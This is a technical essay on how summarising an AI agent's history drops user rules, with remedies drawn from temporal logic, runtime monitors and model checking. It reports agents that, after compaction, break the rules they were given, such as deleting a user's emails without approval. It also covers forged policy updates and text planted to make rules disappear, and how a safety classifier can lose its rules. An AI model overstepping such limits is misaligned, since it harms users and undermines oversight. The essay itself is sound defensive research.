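The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue herself and lists a single news report. Neither source reproduces the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. The missing instruction plausibly explains the first deletions, but not why the agent ignored the later messages. Those were new, so compaction is unlikely to have removed them. The scaffold may not have passed them on while the agent was working, or the model may have disregarded them.

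### When the checker loses the rule too

Yue's instruction was only a request to the model, and nothing in the system's design guaranteed that the model would follow it. Compaction adds a second way for such a request to fail, because the summary of the agent's history can leave it out.

The rule "Delete nothing without approval" is prefix-closed, which means that if a full run obeys it, every beginning of that run does too. Cutting a run short therefore can't break the rule. But compaction removes the rule from the agent's history and lets the run continue. The resulting run, like one with a repaired tool call, is no longer a beginning of the run that would otherwise have followed, so prefix closure doesn't guarantee that it obeys the rule.

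A policy checker that takes its rules from the conversation can lose them when the history is summarised. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and decides which actions can run without asking the user for approval. If the user writes "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks attempts to push code. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that this instruction can be lost if compaction removes the message. For a guarantee that lasts, it recommends adding rules to the settings that always block the action or always require the user's approval. Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier sees the action.

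Auto mode is now the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so many users may be relying on boundaries they stated only in conversation. Suppose the agent breaks a rule one time in ten and the classifier misses one violation in ten. If these failures are independent, a violation gets through one time in a hundred. But if one compaction removes the rule for both the agent and the classifier, the classifier adds little protection against that violation.

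### How often summaries drop rules

To measure the loss, Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long histories, had various compactors shorten them, and used a model to judge whether each rule remained. The 15 rules included an instruction to draft emails but never send them. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long and came from chats, tool use or web research. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the rules.

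That average covers a range from 0% to 98%. Two simple methods, one of which kept only the last five turns, lost almost all the rules. GPT-5.4-mini did best when its prompt had a section for constraints, keeping 98% of rules in the research histories but only 6.7% in the chats. Each chat history consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined together, which probably made the rules easier to overlook. But even in coding work where the rules came from real bug reports, the best compactor kept only 28.6%.

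A rule's position also mattered. With gpt-oss-120b and the same prompt, a rule at the start of a tool-use history had a 36% chance of making it into the summary, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Yet users and developers tend to state standing rules at the start.

Telling the summariser to preserve every rule helped, but not enough. The summariser is a model and may not follow the instruction. In the chats, the instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

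Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer and more realistic tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The task forbids copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary lacked about one of these three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarisation prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

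Repeated compaction makes things worse because each summary builds on the last. If every summary kept a given rule with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the rule was still there after k compactions would be

qᵏ.

The first summary kept about 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept the same share, fewer than 3% of the rules would have remained after ten summaries, but 36% did, probably because some models consistently keep a rule once they have put it in a summary. Nothing in the task would restore the roughly two thirds that were lost.

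This was hard to see in benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues set the scaffold to compact the agent's history at different thresholds, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's history was compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores barely changed. Neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored lower with early compaction on a test of reproducing research papers, with 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

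The researchers call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk. A developer who tracks only the score could therefore conclude that compaction is harmless.

Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Most safety rules belong to the last two groups.

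### From a lost rule to a broken one

A missing rule does no harm unless the agent has an opportunity to break it and takes that opportunity. Let D be the event that the summary drops the rule, O that an opportunity follows, and V that the agent then does what the rule forbade. The chance of all three is

Pr(D) · Pr(O | D) · Pr(V | D, O).

Each test in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so the scoring didn't depend on a model's judgement. The main experiment covered seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions in 1,323 episodes.

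With the rule in the full history, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 47% when they were never given the rule, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Those two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they were never given it, and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. With only 27 episodes per model and condition, this difference could be chance.

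Nearly all of the increase came from rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending cap or a required language. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Tests that use only obvious dangers will therefore miss most of the problem. Chen also shows that someone who can place text in an agent's context can deliberately cause this loss.

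Violation rates depended on both the summariser and the agent. GLM-5.1 looked immune when it summarised its own history in the main experiment, but it broke the rules in 53% of episodes when DeepSeek wrote the summaries. The same DeepSeek summaries led to violations in 93% of episodes with DeepSeek as the agent and only 33% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failures.

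Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to suggest which emails to delete but not delete any until told to. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, a scripted message told it to keep going but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The comparison is between earlier and later parts of the same sessions, so some of the increase may have come from the agent being further along in the task.

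Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still made unapproved deletions in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, an error that repeating the instruction doesn't correct.

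*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an even larger effect in four "high-yield" domains, presumably ones where violations were already common. Agents overstepped their limits in 87% of cases when the summary omitted those limits, and in none when it kept them. The shorter history does not explain the difference, because both groups worked from summaries.

The effect was much smaller when researchers let opportunities to break rules arise naturally. Salle and colleagues looked at ProgramBench runs that had broken no rule before their first compaction, and checked each rule after each summary. Agents went on to break 0.6% of the missing rules and 0.3% of those still present, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The only rule they broke was the internet rule. Among constraints that came up again in the real coding sessions, agents broke 29% of the missing ones and 19% of the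 preserved ones, which could also be chance (p = 0.28).

Some agents also broke rules before they had lost any. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations, 10 had broken a rule before the first compaction. With the two GPT models, most violations came after a summary that lacked the rule, but their summaries lacked most rules nearly all the time, so this timing doesn't show that losing the rules caused the violations.

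In one test in *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), five models worked on tasks with a neutral request and an unsafe tool available. The scaffold had removed or damaged the policy in 20 of the 90 runs, but no model proposed an unsafe action in any run. Zero cases in 20 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. The tool descriptions also contained hints about the policy in every run, and 21 of the 90 responses were malformed. In a separate comparison on disclosing documents, models broke the policy in 4 of 24 runs when it was missing and in none of 24 when it was present.

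| Test | Violations with the rule missing | Violations with the rule present |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, direct request to break the rule | 38% of 315 episodes | 0% of 90 episodes |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 28 of 75 sessions | 2 of 25 sessions |
| *The Missing Boundary* | 87% | 0% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | 23 of 3,940 checks | 3 of 1,040 checks |
| Salle and colleagues, coding sessions | 7 of 24 constraints | 26 of 137 constraints |
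| Santos-Grueiro, neutral request | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 70 runs |

These results are compatible. A missing rule does the most damage when the task leads straight to the forbidden action and that action would otherwise be normal and helpful, such as deleting old emails during an inbox clean-up. A developer can't assume that the model's training will make up for the missing rule in these cases, because without the rule nothing about the action looks wrong.

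### Deletion and inattention

A long context can also cause an agent to break a rule that is still in it. This problem needs a different remedy from the deletion of rules in summaries, because even a perfect summary wouldn't help an agent that has never summarised its history.

Chen used GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of inattention to it. The model never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the history was replaced by a summary that left the rule out, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Deletion alone was therefore enough to cause violations. The test provides little evidence about inattention in long histories, because 5,900 tokens is short for an agent.

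Wang and colleagues measured compliance in tool-use histories of about 100,000 tokens. In most of their tests, the model chose between a compliant and a non-compliant response. In another test, which used six of the 15 rules, the model could respond freely and call tools.

| Model and test | No rule | Rule in the full history | Rule in the history before compaction | Rule repeated after the summary |
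|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, two choices | 46.1% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, two choices | 44.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, two choices | 37.9% | 39.3% | 45.8% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free response | 27.8% | 73.4% | 31.8% | 99.7% |

In the free-response test, results were about 26 percentage points worse when the rule was buried in the full history than when it was repeated at the end. Compacting the history lowered them by another 42 points. Deletion of the rule was the larger problem in this test, but overlooking a rule that was still there was also serious.

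Qwen3 and Gemma-4 almost entirely ignored a rule at the start of a full history, and compaction improved their compliance. A rule is easier to follow when it appears in a short summary, but that can't explain the whole gain. The summariser kept only 18.5% of the rules, which could have raised Qwen3's compliance by about 10 points over the rate with no rule, but the actual rise was 15 points. The shorter context probably changed the model's answers in other ways.

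These are fairly small open models, and larger ones may handle long histories better. But the results in the last column suggest that a developer can address both problems by repeating the rules near the end of the context.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to put standing rules in the system message, if the scaffold preserves it. Chen gave three models the same policy in several ways. Compaction did not increase violations when the policy was in the system message, but it increased them by 50 points when the policy was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and by 33 when it came from a tool.

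Santos-Grueiro found the same pattern by replaying histories from two agent frameworks with artificially tight context limits. Policies in protected positions always stayed in the context, but those in the ordinary history often disappeared, depending on how the framework shortened that history. None of the original histories came close to overflowing, so the replay shows what the frameworks do when context runs short but not how often policies are lost in practice.

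The system message works for rules that the developer knows in advance, but not for an instruction that a user gives halfway through a conversation, as Yue did. Chen's solution is "constraint pinning", in which the scaffold stores such rules separately and inserts them word for word after each compaction. This takes about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Agents with pinned rules also completed 99% of the actions in a test of permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them overcautious.

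Pinning keeps the rule in the context but doesn't ensure that the model follows it. In Chen's tests, a recent message falsely presented as a policy update from the operator led to violations in 17% of episodes. Adding a warning that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine updates need a channel outside the text that the model reads. The 13 sessions in which Wang's agent deleted emails despite a repeated instruction suggest that an agent can also break a rule in its context when nobody is trying to deceive it.

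Pinning also requires identifying the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the scaffold attaches to every summary. The list captured 90.3% to 95.1% of the rules, depending on the type of history, and compliance rose to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most about 13 seconds.

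The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, such as "don't send any emails", catching 88.2% of them on average. If misses are independent, it has about a 53% chance of catching all of them when a user sets five. The extractor also reads only what the user writes, so it misses rules in a policy document that the agent opens with a tool. The published procedure adds rules to the list without removing any. After Yue had approved the deletions, "don't action until I tell you to" would have stayed on the list, and the model would have had to infer that it no longer applied. Showing users the list and letting them edit it would help with all three problems.

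*Slipstream* tests the summary before adopting it. The agent continues working from the full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for the steps it has just taken. This raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. However, the judge can detect the loss of a rule only if the rule affected those few steps. A ban on opening the valve would not affect the agent's steps while it was dealing with the alarm, so the judge could easily accept a summary that omits the ban.

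### When the rules don't fit

An agent may have more rules than the scaffold can fit in the space available. A scaffold that inserts as many as possible will then continue with an incomplete set, and neither the user nor the model will know. Before each call to the model, it can instead check that

Σ_{p ∈ A} |p| ≤ B,

where A is the set of active rules, |p| the length of rule p in tokens, and B the space reserved for rules. If the rules don't fit, the scaffold should fail closed.

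Santos-Grueiro tested this on 48 combinations of rules and limits. When the scaffold inserted the active rules without checking, it continued in 25 cases with some of them missing. With the check, it stopped in all 25. The test covered only whether the rules were in the context, so it doesn't show how many violations the check would prevent.

Before the model chooses an action, the scaffold has to decide which rules are active. The safe choice is to include every rule that could apply to any action available at that point. Including rules that can't apply wastes space. When Santos-Grueiro's scaffold had to insert every rule, active or not, it stopped in all 48 cases, although the active rules alone would have fitted in 23 of them.

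The scaffold should check that the rules will fit before it starts a group of related actions, because stopping can leave a task half finished. It can often make room by shortening old tool results further, or it can split the task so that fewer rules apply to each part.

### Enforcing the rule at the action

A policy checker with its own copy of the rules doesn't depend on the summary. Claude Code's deny rules work this way, and neither the classifier nor a user's request can override them. A rule requiring confirmation before the mail program deleted anything would have protected Yue's inbox whatever the summary contained.

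The rule has to cover every way of performing the action, because a rule that matches one deletion command may not match a script that does the same thing. It is safer to put the check in the tool that talks to the mail server, or to give the agent an account that can't delete messages.

Rules that depend on approval need a reliable record of what the user approved. If the checker relies on the summary for this, a mistake in the summary could record an approval that the user never gave. *Slipstream* gives an example of a similar mistake, in which an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the summary's instruction was to remove them everywhere. The scaffold should therefore record each approval itself, along with the exact action approved.

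However, a checker can't make the agent remember a duty. If compaction during the repair removes the building agent's instruction to switch the alarm back on, the agent won't propose doing so, and the checker will have nothing to assess. As with cancellations, the scaffold can save the command in advance and run it if the agent finishes without switching the alarm back on.

Other instructions, such as "work carefully" or "keep the tone friendly", are too vague to check against each action. Pinning is the best option for these. It is also useful for rules that a checker enforces, because an agent with the rule in its context wastes less time proposing actions that the checker will block.

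### Summarising trusted and untrusted text together

Some scaffolds use information-flow control, which means they label text and enforce rules based on the labels. They might label text by its source, marking a user's instruction as trusted and a web page as untrusted, and use a separate label for confidential text. One rule could be "untrusted text must not decide who receives an email".

When a program combines several pieces of text, the usual rule is that the result takes the most restrictive label of any of them. For a summary C of texts x₁ to xₙ, with λ for the label and ⊔ for the operation that picks the more restrictive label, this means

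λ(C(x₁, …, xₙ)) = λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ).

An agent's history nearly always contains some untrusted text, so a summary of the whole history is labelled untrusted. If the history also contains one confidential file, the summary is labelled confidential too. These labels are technically correct, but they no longer distinguish the user's instructions from a web page. A strict scaffold would then block most of what the agent tries to do, including actions the user requested.

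Labelling the summary as trusted because the agent's own model wrote it would make things worse, since a sentence from a web page could then gain the authority of a user's instruction. Many scaffolds without labels do something similar when they present the summary as a message from the user or the developer.

A scaffold can avoid both problems by never mixing trusted and untrusted text. Santos-Grueiro proposes keeping trusted policies in a separate store, copying them into the context unchanged, and summarising only the untrusted material. A text's authority then depends on where the scaffold got it, not on whether it looks like a policy. Santos-Grueiro presents this as a design pattern and hasn't shown that it works better than reinserting the active rules and checking that they fit.

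Confidential text also has to be summarised separately, so with two levels of trust and two of confidentiality, the scaffold would have to keep up to four summaries. Each summariser would see only part of the history, so it could miss connections between the parts. For example, if a user writes "do what Anna suggests in her email", the trusted summary can include the instruction but not Anna's suggestion. The scaffold can keep a reference to the email next to the instruction, so that the agent can reread the original with its label still attached.

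## Logic and model checking for runs that are cut off

A policy checker with its own copy of the rules still needs a definition of when a run obeys them. The definition is easy for a ban on opening a valve, because the agent has either opened it or not. It is harder for the building agent's duty to switch the alarm back on. Once the agent has switched the alarm off and repaired the device, it may be partway through a correct job, or it may have stopped for good and left the building unprotected. Logicians have defined several ways to judge such a run, which give different verdicts.

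### A logic for endless runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying programs, adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Two of them are enough here. G φ ("always φ") means that φ holds now and at every later step. F φ ("eventually φ") means that φ holds now or at some later step. With `off` and `on` for the actions that switch the alarm off and on, the rule "whenever the agent switches the alarm off, the alarm eventually comes back on" becomes

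G(off → F on).

In standard LTL, a formula is true or false of an infinite run. The formula `F on` ("eventually `on`") is false only if `on` never occurs in the rest of the run, so observing a finite part of the run can't refute it. Infinite runs are a suitable model for a program that should run forever, such as an operating system, but an agent's run ends.

One workaround is to extend the finite run with endless idle steps, much as Alpern and Schneider repeat the last state. The run "off, repair, idle, idle, …" then breaks the rule, and "off, repair, on, idle, idle, …" satisfies it. These results make sense if the run is over. But if the scaffold checks the rule in the middle of the repair, the padded run counts as a violation even though the actual run is going well.

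### When the run is over

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), study a version of LTL for runs that end. It has the same formulas, but "always" and "eventually" reach only as far as the last step. Tools for ordinary LTL can still handle it with the help of a marker called Tail, which is true while the run lasts and false forever afterwards. The alarm rule then becomes

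G(Tail → (off → F(Tail ∧ on))).

An `on` after the end no longer counts, and neither does an `off`.

Some formulas change their meaning on finite runs. Let A mean that the alarm is currently on. On an endless run, GF A means that the alarm is on infinitely often, while FG A means that from some point it stays on. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite run, both mean that A holds at the last step. This matches the building agent's requirement, but a developer who copies "always eventually" from a server's specification gets a much weaker rule than the original. An agent could leave the alarm off all day and satisfy the copied rule by switching it on in the final second. G(off → F on) remains useful on finite runs because "always" doesn't apply directly to "eventually".

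A developer can also use this logic to check whether any run can satisfy a set of rules. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete for finite runs of any length, but only NP-complete if the length has a bound. A cap on the number of steps therefore makes the worst case easier, though still hard. The check is useful for agents because the cap can make the rules impossible to satisfy. If the agent must repair the device, may do so only while the alarm is off, and must finish with the alarm on, it needs three actions. With a cap of two, no run satisfies all the rules, and the developer can discover this before the agent acts.

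### When the run might continue

Finite-trace logic treats the last step as the real end. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (2003), deal with runs that may have stopped early, such as a hardware simulation that someone ended before the circuit had finished its work. They define three views of such a run:

- **Weak:** the formula holds unless something has already gone wrong. In case of doubt, the verdict is true.
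- **Strong:** the formula holds only if the run already contains everything needed to establish it. In case of doubt, the verdict is false.
- **Neutral:** the run gets the traditional verdict for a finite run, which is the same as in finite-trace logic.

In the weak view, every finite run satisfies `F on`, because `on` might still become true later, so every finite run also satisfies the alarm rule. In the strong view, no finite run satisfies any formula that begins with `G`, because a later step might violate it.

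Eisner and colleagues prove that the weak view has a convenient property. Writing ⊨⁻ for "satisfies in the weak view", they show that

w ⊨⁻ φ if and only if u ⊨⁻ φ for every beginning u of w.

The weak view makes every rule prefix-closed, so no cut-off can break one. It does this by dropping the requirement that a cut-off could violate. The run "off, repair" weakly satisfies both the alarm rule and its negation.

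This leniency makes sense for hardware resets, the application Eisner and colleagues examine most closely. A reset cancels the circuit's remaining work and returns the circuit to a known state. Cutting off an agent also cancels its remaining work but doesn't return the building to a known state, so the weak view is a poor test of whether the building is safe.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, argue that two verdicts aren't enough for a run in progress, because a verdict of true or false will sometimes be premature. Their three-valued logic judges a run u by its possible endless continuations:

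- true, if every continuation of u satisfies the formula
- false, if no continuation of u satisfies it
- inconclusive, otherwise.

This works well for the valve rule, whose verdict becomes permanently false once the agent opens the valve. For the alarm rule, the verdict is always inconclusive. After any finite run, the agent might switch the alarm on for good, which would satisfy the rule, or off for good, which would break it. Bauer and colleagues make the same point with requests that need an acknowledgement, and call the result "quite ugly" because such rules are common in practice.

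Their remedy is to split the inconclusive verdict in two. If the three-valued logic gives a definite verdict, the four-valued logic keeps it. Otherwise, it uses the finite-trace verdict and labels it "presumably true" or "presumably false". The two runs then get these verdicts on the alarm rule:

| Way of judging | off, repair | off, repair, on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL with idle steps added forever | false | true |
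| Finite-trace logic | false | true |
| Weak view | true | true |
| Neutral view | false | true |
| Strong view | false | false |
| Three-valued logic | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Four-valued logic | presumably false | presumably true |

While the run can still continue, the scaffold should act on the four-valued verdict. "Presumably false" means the agent still has a duty to perform. The scaffold should then keep other steps from using up the budget needed for that duty, and send the model back to work if it tries to give a final answer. Once the run has ended, the scaffold should switch to the finite-trace verdict. The verdict on "off, repair" is then false, and the scaffold should run its saved command to switch the alarm on, or alert a person.

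The four values also separate failures that a later action can fix from those it can't. If the agent has opened the valve, the verdict on the valve rule is "false", not "presumably false", so letting the agent continue can't improve it.

For a rule like this one, the monitor needs only two states to produce these verdicts. It starts in the "presumably true" state, moves to "presumably false" when it reads `off`, and moves back when it reads `on`. Complicated formulas can require much larger monitors, since the size of a three-valued monitor can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

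The monitor should store its own state instead of reconstructing it from the agent's history. If compaction removes the `off` action and leaves only `repair`, a monitor that restarts from the summary will report "presumably true" while the alarm is off. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) extends the work on truncated runs to runs with missing segments, which are closer to what compaction produces. For this rule, though, the monitor can avoid the problem by storing one bit outside the context window to record whether the alarm is off.

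### Monitors that halt, hold back and insert

Recognising an unfinished duty is easier than making sure that someone performs it. Schneider uses a security automaton to represent a monitor that can only halt a program. The automaton reads each step the program attempts and stops the program if the automaton's current state has no transition for that step. One example uses two states to enforce the rule "no sending after reading a file". The automaton starts in a state that allows every step and moves to the second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so the automaton stops the program if it tries to send.

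Several such monitors can run side by side, and together they enforce all of their rules. Halting a run never breaks a safety property, but it can break the alarm rule. If the agent tries to open the valve during the repair and the valve monitor halts the whole run, the valve stays shut, but the alarm stays off because the monitor has cut the run off before the agent could switch it back on. Refusing only that call and letting the agent continue is therefore safer, as long as the agent can still switch the alarm back on.

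Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study a more powerful kind of monitor called an edit automaton. It can suppress an action that the program attempts, and it can insert actions of its own. With Q for the monitor's states, A for the possible actions and · for no action, its transition function has the form

δ : Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}).

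Given its current state and the attempted action, the monitor moves to a new state and either inserts one action or suppresses the attempted one. To let an action through, it inserts a copy and then suppresses the original.

These two powers let the monitor hold back a whole group of actions. When the agent tries to switch the alarm off and then make the repair, the monitor reports success each time but does nothing. When the agent tries to switch the alarm back on, the monitor carries out all three actions in order. If a limit stops the agent before then, none of the actions has been carried out, so the alarm is still on.

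Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce a large class of rules in this way, which they call renewal properties. A rule P is a renewal property if, for every endless run σ,

P(σ) if and only if every beginning of σ extends to a longer beginning of σ that satisfies P.

A run that satisfies a renewal property keeps returning to points where it could acceptably stop, and the monitor releases the held actions at those points. The theorem also requires that the empty run be acceptable and that a program be able to decide whether any finite run is acceptable. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are rules about repeated transactions.

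The alarm rule belongs to this class when there is one alarm, but not when there are two and their repairs overlap. Suppose the agent switches off alarm 1, then alarm 2, and then repeats four steps forever: switch on 1, switch off 1, switch on 2, switch off 2. Each alarm is always switched back on eventually, but after the first action the two are never on at the same time, so the monitor would hold back every action forever. Ligatti and colleagues use the same argument for a program that opens and closes resources, and conclude that an edit automaton can enforce the rule only for a single resource. The developer could avoid the problem by having the agent switch each alarm back on before it switches off another.

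As with the trip bookings, holding back fails if the agent needs a real result. Most repairs need one, because the agent has to see whether the device works.

A monitor that can insert actions still cannot repair a run after it is cut off. Its transition function takes an attempted action as input, and the agent attempts nothing after the cut-off, so the monitor cannot act again. If it has let the agent switch the alarm off, for example, it cannot switch the alarm back on once the run stops. The construction therefore releases held actions only at points where the output would be acceptable even if no more input came.

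A scaffold can get round this by treating the end of the run as an event. Whenever a limit ends the run, it sends `stopped` to the monitor, which responds by inserting `on`. If the agent is cut off after attempting `off` and `repair`, the possible monitors lead to these outcomes:

| Monitor | What happens in the building | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Can only halt, allows the alarm to go off | off, repair | device repaired, alarm off |
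| Can only halt, never allows the alarm to go off | nothing | device not repaired, alarm on |
| Holds actions back until the group is complete | nothing | device not repaired, alarm on |
| Inserts `on` when it receives `stopped` | off, repair, on | device repaired, alarm on |

Only the last monitor gets the repair done and the alarm back on, but it has to keep running after the agent stops. The monitor that holds actions back also has to keep running until it has released all three actions, because a crash partway through could leave the alarm off. In both cases, the limits should apply to the agent and not to the monitor.

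Refusing an agent's wrong steps can prevent many failures, but not all of them. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents on projects whose steps depended on one another. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others again after the agent had finished them. With only the conversation to go on, Qwen3-235B without per-turn reasoning handled 38% of projects perfectly. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. Adding a gate that refused wrong steps raised it to 98%.

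The gate blocks repeated steps, cancelled steps and, if it has the right dependencies, steps that come too early. It can't make the agent take a step the agent has left out, so the remaining errors include omissions. The high success rate depends partly on the instructions that accompany the gate and on a component that works out which step the user means. On a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from free text when to act, enforcing that component's output made a smaller model do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

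### Adding the limits to the model

A monitor checks one run as it happens. A model checker takes a formal description of a system, explores every state the system can reach, and either confirms that a condition always holds or returns a run that violates it. It can find problems caused by cut-offs only if the description includes cut-offs.

A developer can add them with two extra variables. One is the remaining budget b, and the other records whether the run is still going. With s for everything else in the state, the system has two kinds of transition:

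(s, b, running) → (s′, b − c, running), if an action leads from s to s′ and costs c ≤ b

(s, b, running) → (s, b, stopped), in every state.

"Running" has the same role as De Giacomo and Vardi's Tail. The run has to be able to stop after every step, even with an ample budget, because a crash can also end it, as can the language model by writing a final answer too early. The check should also allow for the language model attempting any permitted action at any time, since nobody can list in advance what it will do.

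A state is "acceptable" if the run is allowed to end there. The condition to check is G(stopped → acceptable). Since the run can stop in any reachable state, this is equivalent to requiring every reachable state to be acceptable. A requirement on every reachable state is the simplest kind to check.

For the alarm, the check fails at once. The counterexample is "off, stopped", and no budget is large enough to prevent it. The developer then adds the recovery procedure to the description, so that if a run stops with the alarm off, the scaffold switches it on. Suppose this costs one unit from the same budget. The condition for every running state is now

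alarm on, or b ≥ 1.

Suppose that switching the alarm off costs one unit, the repair costs two or three, and switching the alarm on costs one. If the agent follows its instructions, the checker finds these states:

| Run so far | Alarm | Units left from 4 | Units left from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | on | 4 | 5 |
| off | off | 3 | 4 |
| off, repair for 2 | off | 1 | 2 |
| off, repair for 3 | off | 0 | 1 |
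| off, repair for 2, on | on | 0 | 1 |
| off, repair for 3, on | on | not reachable | 0 |

A budget of four units fails because a repair can use up the units needed to switch the alarm back on. A budget of five passes, but only if the agent follows its instructions. If the agent may attempt anything, the checker finds the run "off, repair, repair", in which each repair uses two units and the budget reaches zero with the alarm off. With a larger budget, the agent can repeat the repair more times and still run out with the alarm off.

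The reserve rule for budgets solves this by letting a step begin only if the worst case would still leave enough budget to reach safety. The repair can use three units and recovery uses one, so the scaffold starts a repair only when at least four units are left. An agent that began with five units has at most two after one repair, so the scaffold does not start a second. With this rule in the description, the condition holds for every starting budget and every choice the agent makes.

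The developer should also check that some run completes the job, because a scaffold that refused every action would pass the first check. With a budget of four units, the reserve rule lets the agent switch the alarm off, which leaves three units, and then blocks the repair. The condition about the alarm holds, but no run repairs the device.

To be realistic, the description should split a tool call that can time out into at least two steps, sending the request and receiving the reply, with a possible stop between them. After such a stop, it should allow for the action having happened, not having happened, or happening later. Tracking a budget of 100,000 tokens one token at a time would greatly increase the number of states, so the developer can count in blocks of 1,000, rounding each step's token use up and the starting budget down.

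Compaction needs no extra step if the description already allows the language model to attempt any action, because an agent that has forgotten a rule can't do anything that an unrestricted agent couldn't. Losing instructions therefore can't invalidate a proof that depends only on the policy checker and the scaffold, provided that the checker's own rules and records stay intact, but it can invalidate a proof that assumes the agent will follow its prompt.

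A developer can easily hide cut-offs by accident. Suppose the developer leaves out the stop and adds a fairness assumption that the agent never puts off an available step forever. This assumption is standard for operating systems, where a scheduler eventually gives every program a turn. An agent that has switched the alarm off can always switch it on again, so under this assumption it eventually does, and the checker confirms G(off → F on). The proof is correct, but a token limit can make the fairness assumption false.

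### Clocks and deadlines

An ordinary model checker treats a stopped system as frozen, so it can't check the rule that the alarm is never off for more than ten minutes. Timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s, add clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock or depend on its value, and a state can limit how long the system stays in it. The clocks have infinitely many possible values, but a program can work out which states are reachable by grouping those values into finitely many regions.

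For the alarm, the developer adds a clock x that starts from zero when the agent switches the alarm off. The checker looks for a reachable state in which the alarm is off and x is greater than ten minutes. It finds one straight away, because the run can stop after the agent switches the alarm off, and more than ten minutes can then pass.

One remedy is an alarm that switches itself back on when x reaches ten. The deadline then holds even if the agent, the scaffold and the monitor all fail. But if a repair can take twelve minutes, the checker will find a run in which the alarm comes back on during the repair, which breaks the rule that repairs happen only while the alarm is off. An untimed check could easily miss this conflict. The developer has to let the alarm stay off longer or find a quicker repair.

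Deadlines also help a monitor reach definite verdicts. "No program waits forever for a resource" is a liveness property, so a monitor can never observe a violation. Schneider points out that a maximum waiting time turns it into a safety property, because a program still waiting when the time runs out has violated it. Likewise, "the alarm comes back on within ten minutes" becomes definitely false after ten minutes without an `on`. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also apply their three-valued verdicts to timed rules in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*.

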